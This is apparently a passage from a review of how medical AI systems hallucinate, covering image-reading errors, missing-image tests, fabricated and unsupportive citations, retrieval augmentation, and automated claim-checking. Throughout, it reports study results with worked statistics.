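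Their review also covers errors in the image itself, which arise before a model writes the report. Some scanners use AI to build a full MRI or CT image from incomplete measurements, and this software can add structures that the patient doesn't have. A radiologist who checks a report of such a structure against the image won't catch the error, because the image shows the structure too.

### Comparing the output with expert readings

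The most direct test is to have radiologists check a model's answer against the same image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 images, 60 each from X-ray, CT and MRI. Each model received every image twice, once with only a request for the most likely diagnosis and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint as well. Two radiologists then checked the answers for findings that were not in the image and for misidentified scan types or body regions.

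| Result | Image only | Image and patient details |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 1,026 of 1,260 (81.4%) | 849 of 1,260 (67.4%) |
| Wrong scan type or body region | 86 (6.8%) | 31 (2.5%) |
| Correct diagnosis | 134 (10.6%) | 302 (24.0%) |

In total, 1,875 of 2,520 assessments (74.4%) contained a hallucination. The article reports a rate of 83.5% for the image-only condition, but its counts give 81.4%. Almost all the hallucinations were invented findings. The longer prompt told the model whether the image was an X-ray, a CT or an MRI, which makes the fall in misidentified scans less impressive.

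Google's Gemini 2.0 did best, with hallucinations in 51.7% of its answers. The radiologists judged that the findings it described fitted its diagnosis in 172 of 180 cases, but 78 of its 180 answers with patient details contained a hallucination. A description that fits the diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the finding exists.

These rates should not be applied to a current product. The team used the models between December 2024 and March 2025, gave them a single image from each study, and asked a question that assumed a disease was present. They also did not give radiologists the same task for comparison.

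Wang and Li tested somewhat newer models on 856 chest X-rays. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made an error in 71.1% of answers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 71.2%, but these figures include omissions. They checked the answers against labels that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports, so a real finding that the radiologist didn't mention would count as invented.

The error rate also depended heavily on the type of question. GPT-5.1 made errors in 87% of open descriptions, 97% of answers to a request for possible diagnoses, and 30% of answers to a yes-or-no question about one finding. The 97% is partly an artefact, because a list of possible diagnoses includes diseases that the patient doesn't have. Yes-or-no questions can make a model look more accurate than it is. Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of only 20.8% on them, but it mostly answered "yes", which was the right answer to 79% of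 the questions. When Wang and Li gave equal weight to present and absent findings, its accuracy was 52.7%, close to chance.

On normal X-rays, which have no abnormalities to miss, GPT-5.1 made errors in 54% of answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 89%. The six models most often invented common findings: lung opacity, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. They missed 71% of pneumothoraces (air around the lung that can make it collapse) and 75% of fractures, though only 18 images had a fracture. This pattern is consistent with the models favouring frequent phrases.

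Requiring several models to agree on a finding reduces fabricated findings but causes more real ones to be missed. When Wang and Li accepted a finding only if it appeared in the output of at least three of the six models, rather than any one, the fabrication rate fell from 33% to 5%, but the share of real findings missed rose from 12% to 53%.

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has tested models, including those of 2026, on Radiology's Last Exam, a set of deliberately difficult cases. The lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the first version in November 2025, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists. The second version has 200 cases and deducts points for confident wrong answers but not for "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident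 even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so much of the gap seems to come from confident mistakes. Because the exam scores diagnoses, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model reported a finding that isn't there. The model may have misinterpreted a real shadow.

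Expert comparison can reveal every kind of error in the table, provided the experts also have the earlier scans. It can't show why a correct answer was correct, since the model may have guessed it from the question. Its reliability also depends on the experts. When Yang and colleagues compared chest X-ray reports, they excluded two radiologists whose ratings barely agreed with those of the two chest specialists.

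### The "basilar ganglia" in Google's Med-Gemini paper

The same paper contains a well-known error in a sample report on a head CT, where Med-Gemini described an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an area of tissue killed by a past stroke. The brain has basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but no basilar ganglia. The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that none of the paper's more than 50 authors caught the mistake, but the neurologist Bryan Moore did. Google first changed the term in its blog post without saying so. After Moore objected publicly, it restored the original and said in an added caption that "basilar" was a common mis-transcription that the model had learned from its training data.

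Google's explanation is plausible and fits the way these models take wording from other reports, but whether the infarct exists is more important. The radiologist's report does not mention one. Google maintains that the model found an infarct the radiologist had missed, and the paper presents the model's report as a correct example. Yet the next sentence of that report states that no infarction is seen, which could mean no recent one or could be a contradiction. Someone has to look at that spot on the scan to settle this. A spelling check against a list of anatomical terms would catch "basilar ganglia", but it would accept "basal ganglia infarct" for a patient with a healthy brain.

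The paper's systematic results are better evidence about the model than this one phrase. One radiologist graded the model's reports on 92 head and neck CT scans and judged that 53% would have led to correct care, but only 17% were at least as good as the original reports. Some of the model's reports would have led to wrong care where the original would not. About half of these missed findings, and the other half included hallucinated ones, such as bleeding under the skull.

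### Removing or swapping the image

A simple way to test whether a description depends on the image is to leave the image out. The model should then reply that it received no image. Asadi and colleagues gave models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about missing images. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions like those evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. In repeated medical requests, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases more often than normal results, including heart attacks and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

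In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tried this with newer models and found large differences between them. Vohra told the models that one image was attached, but attached none, and described the patient by age, sex and race. The 12 patient descriptions and three image types made 36 combinations.

| Model | Combinations with an invented diagnosis | Highest rate for any combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 36 | 77% named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for a 32-year-old Black patient's chest X-ray |
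| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 36 | 94% named melanoma for a 65-year-old white man's "skin mole" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A minority | 3% named sarcoidosis for a 32-year-old Black woman's chest X-ray |

When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude stopped giving a diagnosis and declined all 100 times, but GPT-5.4 kept naming the same skin condition. Testing only one wording can therefore make a model look much safer or more dangerous than it is. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the diagnoses, which were made without an image, came from prejudice in the training text or knowledge of who gets which disease.

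In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in the written explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the separate diagnosis field. A doctor who read the explanation would probably have noticed the problem. Hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would have passed on a melanoma diagnosis, so a hospital needs to test the field that its software reads.

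Images do go missing, for instance when an upload fails, and the test is cheap enough for any hospital to run. But a model that invents a diagnosis when it has no image may still read a real one correctly, and a model that always notices a missing image can still misread an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

Researchers can apply the same idea to a whole set of exam questions and calculate how much of the accuracy survives without images:

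$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models had average mirage scores of 70% to 80% on six question sets, with medical sets at the upper end. A Japanese radiology board exam shows the same pattern. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 67% of the questions correctly from the text alone and 72% with the images, which works out to a mirage score of 93% (67 divided by 72).

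Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. It scored higher than the leading image models on new questions from the same collection, and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model had learned patterns in how the questions were written, so a high score on that collection doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays.

One proposal is to delete every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. After this deletion, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on one set of medical questions and from 61.5% to 15.4% on a set of microscopy questions. Blind guessing among five options would score 20%, so the deletion itself must be lowering the scores, probably because it leaves the questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The new scores are useful for ranking the models that were compared,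 but they don't measure how well any model performs in absolute terms.

Swapping the image is a harder test than removing it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to decline to answer when given a blank image, an unrelated image or a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The remaining errors occur mostly when the right and wrong images look alike. This is also the likely mix-up in a hospital, where a clerk might file one patient's chest X-ray under another's name. No model can be expected to detect that error from the picture alone.

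Swapping the image can also show whether a description depends on it. A tester can ask the model the same question about a normal chest X-ray and then about one with a large collapsed lung. If the two descriptions are nearly identical, the model is not using the image for this task. If they differ, the image had some influence, but the second description may still be wrong. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly compares answers with and without the image, because a tester can't tell from a single answer what it was based on.

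### Changing the clinical history

Another test is to keep the image fixed and change the patient details given to the model. In the evaluation by von der Stück and colleagues, adding patient details more than doubled the share of correct diagnoses, but it also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. The models' explanations often cited the symptoms or the patient's age and nothing in the image.

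Models from 2026 show the same dependence in a case from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), by a company that sells a competing radiology model. The chest X-ray showed very many tumours that had spread to both lungs. From the image alone, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Gemini model all reported pneumonia or COVID-19. When given the patient's history, Claude and Gemini correctly reported the tumours, but GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia. The company has a reason to pick cases in which its rivals fail, so this case doesn't indicate how often such errors happen.

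Small changes to a question can affect what a model finds in an image. The Verge describes how the radiologist Judy Gichoya showed Google's MedGemma a rib X-ray. The model found the problem when her question included the patient's age and sex, but reported a normal chest when she asked only what it could see.

An answer that changes with the patient's history is not always a fault, since radiologists also use the history to interpret images. A planted-error test, which supplies a false history, is more informative. For example, it can show that a model reports a tumour on a normal X-ray because the request mentions "known lung cancer". If the model reports the X-ray as normal, it could still invent a finding in response to a different phrase, or without any suggestion in the text.

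### Tying each finding to a marked region

A hospital can also require the model to mark where each finding is, so the radiologist doesn't have to search the whole scan. CXR-VisHal, one of the benchmarks Alshahrani and Behzad list for this skill, tests whether a model can locate a finding on a chest X-ray as well as name it.

Some systems instead produce a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes heatmaps that change with the question, as they should if the model uses different parts of the image to detect a fracture and pneumonia. A heatmap over the wrong organ is a clear warning. Even when it covers the right organ, the model may have misclassified a harmless shadow there as a tumour.

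Marked regions are the best protection against findings reported on the wrong side or in the wrong location, and they make invented findings quicker to expose. They don't reveal omissions, because a missed finding has no mark. They also help little with a statement such as "no fracture", which refers to every bone in the image. To partly address omissions, Yang and colleagues started a sentence about a particular region or organ and let the model complete it. In their examples, this recovered emphysema and fluid in the lungs that the first report had left out. All the examples they show are successes, though, and a prompt that helps the model find a real abnormality might also lead it to invent one.

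### How many of the reported findings are real

Even a model that does well on these tests can produce mostly false findings if the disease is rare. In an invented example, 2% of patients have a condition, the model detects 95% of those cases (its sensitivity), and it reports the condition in 5% of patients who don't have it. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition, and the model finds 19 of them. It also reports the condition in 49 of the other 980. Only 19 of the 68 reported findings, or about 28%, are real. In general,

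$$\text{share real}=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

where *p* is the share of patients with the condition, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-finding rate. If 20% of the patients had the condition, 83% of the findings would be real with exactly the same model. A hospital that tests a tool on a collection full of sick patients will therefore overestimate how far it can trust a positive finding in routine screening.

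False findings become more likely when the model checks for many conditions at once. If it checked for 12 conditions, each with an independent 5% false-finding rate, about 46% of healthy patients would receive at least one false finding.

### Narrow image software and the case for reading first

Regulators have authorised many programs that read medical images for narrow tasks, such as detecting a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Such a program typically gives a score or a mark for each item on a fixed list. It can raise false alarms, but it can't invent a comparison with an earlier scan or name a disease outside its list. A general chatbot can comment on anything, so it is much harder to test.

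Reader studies suggest that software built for narrow tasks helps radiologists. In one study summarised by Alshahrani and Behzad, radiologists detected 79.2% of collapsed lungs without AI assistance and 96.5% with it. Their detection rate for fluid around the lung hardly changed, from 88.9% to 89.5%. False alarms did not increase significantly. Not every figure in the review is reliable, since it gives the reduction in false alarms after a radiologist's check as 84% in one place and 18% in another.

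The argument for having the radiologist read the image first is that AI errors then do less damage. If the software reports a nodule that isn't there, she has already examined the lung and only has to look again. If it misses something, she is no worse off than without it. When the AI writes the first draft of the report, she may accept both its invented findings and its omissions.

Alshahrani and Behzad describe a large trial at two Dutch institutions in which software checked 25,104 chest X-rays against the radiologists' readings and flagged 5,289 possible discrepancies. Experts confirmed 47 of these as clinically relevant findings that the radiologists had missed, or one for every 534 X-rays. This is a benefit for those patients, but experts had to review about 112 flags to find each one.

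Some evidence also supports the opposite order. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports an evaluation with over 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images in which radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when Aidoc's First Read platform helped draft their reports. Gichoya told The Verge in 2025 that AI drafts contained so many hallucinations that most radiologists couldn't work with them, but better software may have weakened that objection. Neither the Dutch trial nor the Aidoc evaluation compared the two orders directly. A general chatbot invents findings often and unpredictably, so reading the image first still seems clearly safer when using one.

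## Checking an answer against the sources it cites

A doctor who asks an AI assistant how to treat a rare infection usually has no answer of her own to compare with its answer, unlike a radiologist who has read an image before seeing the AI's report. Many assistants therefore attach references. These also matter legally, because US rules for some software depend on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation.

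*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation and what she intends to do. The usual list of links under an answer addresses only the first question, and not always reliably.

### The procedure

1. Split the answer into single claims. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, describe a statement that several treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The cited article covered two of them and never mentioned two others, so the citation is good for only part of the sentence.
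2. Confirm that each source exists. Search for the title in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles, and compare the authors, journal and year. Finding the reference in another paper's list is not enough. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, found invented references in the peer-reviewed literature, and the rate was accelerating.
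3. Open the source. A link can lead to a different document from the one named, which happened often enough that *Prompt matters* (2024), a study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, had a separate category for it. For a dose, open the label or the full article, since an abstract may leave out the doses for particular groups of patients.
4. Decide whether it supports the claim. The passage should concern the same drug, the same kind of patient and the same outcome. This takes judgement. When three people with biomedical training rated 100 pairs of claims and abstracts for Jin and colleagues as supporting, neutral or contradicting, each of them matched the consensus they later reached in only 73 to 78 cases.
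5. Ask whether the source is current and applies to this patient. A newer guideline may have replaced it, or the trial may have excluded people with kidney disease. Location matters too. In *Promise or Precaution* (2026), eleven clinicians in six countries put questions on ten common conditions to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Searches from the United States agreed better with management guidelines than those from elsewhere.

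### Citation recall and citation precision

Two percentages describe the result of the first four steps:

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose that the reference tool from the earlier hypothetical case, the one that gave a patient with poor kidney function four times the right dose, had produced this answer:

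| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug treats this infection. | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The ordinary adult dose is 500 mg twice a day. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The kidneys remove most of the drug. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| It can cause tendon pain. | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Antacids reduce its absorption. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Doctors should avoid it in pregnancy. | 2 | 1 | Yes |
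| The dose in poor kidney function is 500 mg twice a day. | 1 | 0 | No |
| Older patients need no extra monitoring. | 0 | 0 | No |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 6 of 8 |

Citation recall is 6/8, or 75%, and citation precision is 7/10, or 70%. The last claim has no citation, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. A buyer should ask for both figures, because a developer could raise precision by making the tool cite less, and could raise recall by attaching several sources to every claim in the hope that one supports it.

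Every claim counts equally in the percentages, but in this answer the unsupported claim about kidney function is the one that would harm the patient. A doctor who checked only the first few references would find nothing wrong. The percentages also depend on how "supported" is defined. Jin and colleagues included partial support, which gives higher figures than the strict definition above.

Neither figure measures truth. A true claim can carry the wrong reference, and a tool can report a mistaken article faithfully.

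### When chatbots invented the references

Early chatbots often failed at the second step. Aljamaan (2024) proposed a Reference Hallucination Score, based on six bibliographic items, such as the title, and the reference's relevance to the question. A higher score means more hallucination. Six chatbots received the same ten medical prompts, each asking for ten references. Google's Bard gave none. ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and the research tools Elicit and SciSpace scored 1. Of the 500 references, 169 (33.8%) had a hallucinated title and 308 (61.6%) were not relevant to the question.

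Checking whether a cited article matches the prompt's keywords is a weaker test than checking whether it supports the claim, because an article on the right disease can still contradict the sentence that cites it. But even with the weaker test, the study showed how much the choice of tool mattered.

General models still invent references when they write them from memory, and how often they do so depends heavily on the topic. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) found that GPT-4o fabricated 1 of 35 references in a general review of major depression and 11 of 24 in a specialised review of binge eating disorder. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination, in which models are most likely to get rarely repeated facts wrong. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on neurological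 intensive care without any search step and found that 27% of a GPT model's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated.

Newer versions of ChatGPT have not clearly solved the problem. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) used recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines and found that only 49.34% of the references were correct in every detail, though even a typo counted as an error. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* (2026) examined a single output with 45 references. Of these, 11 were fully accurate, 19 were real but had errors, and 15 could not be found in PubMed.

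Tools that search a medical collection before answering do far better on this test. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) compared OpenEvidence with four general chatbots on questions about a birth defect of the penis. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked every citation in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts.

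| Tool | Source | References | Invented or untraceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* | 176 | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT-4o | *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* | 33 | 15% |
| DeepSeek | The same | 39 | 33% |
| ChatGPT-5 | *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | 2,736 | 7.13% |
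| ChatGPT-5.3 | *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* | 45 | 33.3% |
| OpenEvidence | *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* | 47 | 0% |
| OpenEvidence | Lotan and colleagues | 4,979 | 0% |

A model can also have a low fabrication rate because its references are vague. In the hypospadias comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 references, but 34 of them mentioned a guideline without enough detail to find it.

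### Real sources that do not say what the answer claims

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with references in seven different formats. To check whether each reference existed, they tried to match it to a PubMed article. They then used their own checking model to judge whether the article's title and abstract supported the claim.

In the five ordinary reference styles, between 45% and 83% of references matched a real article. Of those that matched, 43% to 56% did not support the claim they were cited for, and GPT-5 did about as badly as GPT-4o. If three quarters of an answer's references exist and half of those support their claims, fewer than four in ten of its references are both real and supportive of the claim.

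When the prompt asked for PubMed article numbers, every reference matched an article, but 96% of GPT-4o's references and 86% of GPT-5's did not support the claim. An automatic check that each reference exists would have passed all of them. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so a made-up number of about the right size will usually belong to some article.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the full text of an article may support a claim that its abstract doesn't mention. The checking model also makes mistakes. The two models apparently answered without searching, so their results are a poor guide to how a tool that does search would perform.

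SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, examined whether cited sources supported the answers of models with and without retrieval. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers in either group. Retrieval removes most invented references, but a doctor still has to open the real ones to check that they support the answer.

### Independent evaluations of OpenEvidence

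*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, reports the company's claim that over 40% of US physicians consult OpenEvidence daily. The review found only eleven evaluations of the platform up to January 2026. OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations and did best on questions that a guideline answers directly. Its performance varied more on complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted sources that it had cited accurately.

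Lotan and colleagues checked whether references existed and what kind they were, but not whether they supported the answers, so their study did not test that second kind of error. They found no confirmed fabrication among 4,979 citations, so the true fabrication rate is very likely below 0.1%. Five authors from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, apparently pharmacists and librarians, did check support. They asked OpenEvidence about drug treatment and found inaccuracies in how it summarised its sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice by a group of health librarians. The notice gives no error rate.

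Lotan and colleagues' numbers also work out to about 33 citations per answer. At two minutes each, checking them all would take more than an hour, so a doctor with a patient waiting has to start with the claim she is about to act on. Whether doctors open any of the sources in practice is a separate question.

Other evaluations scored the answers but not the citations. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes two. In one, three pharmacists graded answers to 30 drug questions, and OpenEvidence averaged 17.82 out of 25, ahead of ChatGPT at 15.72 but significantly below human pharmacists. The other tested four tools on long-acting antipsychotic injections. OpenEvidence gave one wrong answer and was 95% accurate, against 40% for ChatGPT, but one error in about 20 questions is compatible with a true error rate as high as 25%. Most of the four tools' mistakes were about what to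 do after a missed dose, which a doctor might need to look up.

Comparisons of overall quality are easy to dispute. Spichak (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study that compared OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models. OpenEvidence's cofounder complained of data contamination, which usually means that the test questions were in a model's training data. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. Disputes over an audit of whether cited articles support the answers would be easier to settle, since anyone can open the articles.

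### How retrieval augmentation works

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) presents a fairly typical system that answers questions about prostate and breast cancer in four steps.

1. Software converts the treatment guidelines to plain text and cuts them into overlapping passages of 512 tokens.
2. A small language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
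3. When a doctor asks a question, the same small model turns it into a list of numbers too. The software then ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

4. The seven passages with the highest similarity go to the main model along with the question, and it writes the answer.

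Here *q* is the list for the question and *d* is the list for a passage. The passages make the right words much more probable, but the model can still produce other words.

### Where retrieval fails

The search can return the wrong passage. A passage on the ordinary adult dose has nearly the same wording as one on the dose in kidney failure, so it may rank just as high. Splitting the text into passages can also separate a dosing table from the line specifying which patients it is for. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds irrelevant text. Vladika and colleagues tried retrieving three to ten passages and settled on seven.

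The model may have the right passage and still misread it. For example, a trial might find fewer hospital admissions, and the model's answer might give this as fewer deaths. A quick look at the reference won't reveal this error, because the article is real, recent and about the right drug.

Sources may also conflict. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* cites a finding that contradictory documents lower a retrieval system's accuracy by up to 20%, because the model blends the contradiction into its answer without showing it to the user. It proposes giving more weight to newer evidence and stronger study designs, and discarding related but clinically irrelevant passages. This should help, but if two current guidelines disagree, a doctor would be better off seeing both, since she may know which one her hospital follows.

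Finally, the model may add something from its training that no passage contains. If the surrounding sentences have sound citations, a reader can easily assume that those citations support the addition too.

### A test of retrieval on 213 prescriptions

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested how much giving a model documents reduces hallucination when the search step cannot pick the wrong passage. They ran Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, on a server inside a Shanghai hospital. It checked for problems in a random sample of 213 outpatient prescriptions that the hospital issued in October and November 2025.

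The researchers had split the package inserts into five fields: indications, dosage, contraindications, interactions and precautions for special groups. The software looked up each drug by its code and copied the matching fields into the prompt, so it did not need to compare meanings. If a code had no match, the software flagged the drug for a pharmacist instead of fetching a similar entry. All the drugs in the test had a match.

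The model reviewed every prescription twice, once with the inserts and once without. Two senior pharmacists marked any statement that contradicted the insert or established guidance, and a more senior colleague settled disagreements. The model hallucinated in its reviews of 42 of the 213 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and 10 (4.7%) with them.

| | Hallucination with inserts | No hallucination with inserts | Total |
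|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination without inserts | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| No hallucination without inserts | 1 | 170 | 171 |
| Total | 10 | 203 | 213 |

Because the model reviewed the same prescriptions both times, the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores the 179 prescriptions with the same result in both runs, and asks whether the other 34 split evenly. If the inserts made no difference, about 17 should have improved and 17 worsened. In fact 33 improved and 1 worsened. With *b* and *c* for these two counts and a small correction for using whole numbers,

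$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|33-1|-1)^2}{33+1}=\frac{31^2}{34}=28.26$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. An exact calculation shows that it would produce a split at least as uneven as 33 to 1 about four times in a billion, so the inserts almost certainly helped.

The inserts helped much less with drug interactions. Without them, the model made 19 dosing errors, invented 16 interactions and gave 7 false indications. With them, interaction errors fell by half, to 8, while all other errors fell from 26 to 2. A dose is printed in one field of one insert, and the model only has to copy it. For an interaction, the model has to combine several inserts, and if an insert names only a class of drugs, it also has to work out whether the patient's other drug belongs to that class. Most of the remaining interaction errors were in prescriptions with more than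 two drugs, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the model goes beyond the supplied text when the inserts overlap.

The tool warns too often about interactions, but it may also miss real ones. The study could not test this because none of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction.

The 4.7% may also be too low. The pharmacists judged only the problems the model reported, so they would have missed an invented reason for approving a prescription. They also did not grade severity. The inserts were part of the standard for judging the answers, so the test partly measured how faithfully the model repeated them. The model had no kidney results, so it could have quoted the right dosing table without knowing that the patient needed it.

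Two junior pharmacists also reviewed the prescriptions with and without the assisted tool. They found 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions alone and 61 with the tool. The average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, not counting the 15 to 30 seconds the model had spent on each prescription beforehand. But the pharmacists accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms. Warnings, like findings on scans, are also less reliable where the problem is rarer. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the tool's warnings were right in this sample, where 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, but that only 35% would be right if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

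### Letting software check the claims

Few doctors have an hour to check an answer, so developers are trying to automate the procedure. Vladika and colleagues' system splits each answer into single facts, typically seven, and searches the guidelines again for each one. GPT-4o then labels each fact true or false. If a fact is false, GPT-4o rewrites it and checks it again, up to three times. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites the whole answer.

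Medical experts then judged the labels. Sensitivity is the share of wrong facts that the checker flagged, and specificity is the share of correct facts that it did not flag.

| Questions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 96% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
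| 40 real cases from a hospital tumour board | 46% | 99% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 100% | 7.7% | 3% |

The article's summary gives a hallucination detection rate of 80%. This seems to be the 78% in the first row, which covers all wrong facts on the questions used for tuning. For hallucinations alone, the rates in the three cancer sets were 50%, 38% and 25%, each based on a few cases.

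The high specificity overstates the checker's usefulness, because wrong facts were rare. Hallucinations and inaccuracies together made up about 3% of the facts in the second set, so a checker that approved everything would have been right about 97% of the time. With a sensitivity of 47%, about 1.6% of the facts this checker approved would still be wrong, which is roughly half the original rate. Its rejections are more informative, since every fact it marked false in that set was wrong.

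Developers can trade missed errors for false objections. When Vladika and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompts, sensitivity rose from 44% to 78%, but the share of objections that were correct fell from 95% to 61%.

GPT-4o both wrote and checked these answers, so if it misreads a passage when writing, it may well misread it the same way when checking and approve the error. Fetching new passages for each fact, instead of reusing those behind the original answer, avoids part of this problem and improved both sensitivity and precision. The checker also accepts the doctor's question as a source, so that it doesn't reject facts about the patient that no guideline could contain. It would therefore probably approve a false detail introduced by the question, which is the weakness that planted-error tests expose.

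Checking an answer with a different model from the one that wrote it should reduce shared errors, but perhaps not by much. Jin and colleagues had three models judge whether articles supported claims, and compared the verdicts with a human consensus on 100 pairs. On a five-point scale, the individual models matched the consensus in 62, 70 and 73 cases, and their combined verdict matched it in 74. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, combining the verdicts should have helped more. The same passages may be hard for all three models, or some of the human labels may be wrong. A direct test would compare how many errors the model that wrote the answers and a different model each miss when checking the same set of answers.

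Jin and colleagues trained a model small enough to run cheaply, and it judged about 73% of claims correctly across five sets of test questions, about the same as GPT-5. When they reviewed a sample of its apparent errors, around 70% were defensible answers or badly worded claims, so its real accuracy is probably higher.

A hospital also has to decide what the software does when a check fails. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes an intensive care warning system that then replaces the AI's explanation with a fixed template. Boulanger has not yet tested the explanations in clinical use. A reference tool might only need to mark the doubtful sentence and show the cited passage beside it.

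Automated checkers are already useful for choosing what people should read first. Jin and colleagues ran their checker on about 57,000 cited statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, and it flagged some 2,700 as contradicting their own source. Reviewers read 100 of these and confirmed 32, including 17 about whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before a knee replacement improved physical function twelve weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit. If those 100 are typical, roughly 860 of the statements, or 1.5%, contradict their sources, not counting any that the checker missed. An assistant could quote such a guideline word for word and cite it correctly, and a doctor would discover the mistake only by opening the guideline's own reference.

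## Judging whether the reasoning shown can be relied on

A reference lets a doctor check a single statement, but it doesn't show how an assistant got from several statements to a diagnosis. Many products therefore also display what vendors and researchers often call traceable reasoning. The phrase covers four different things, and a product can offer one without the others.

### Four things called traceable reasoning

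| What the product provides | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sources | Which documents can a reader check the answer against? | Whether the model relied on them |
| A written reasoning trace | What argument does the model give for its answer? | Whether that argument produced the answer |
| A map of influential image regions or inputs | Which parts of the image or record affected the output most? | What the model took them to mean |
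| A log of inputs, versions and outputs | What went into the software, which version ran, and what came out? | Why this output followed from that input |

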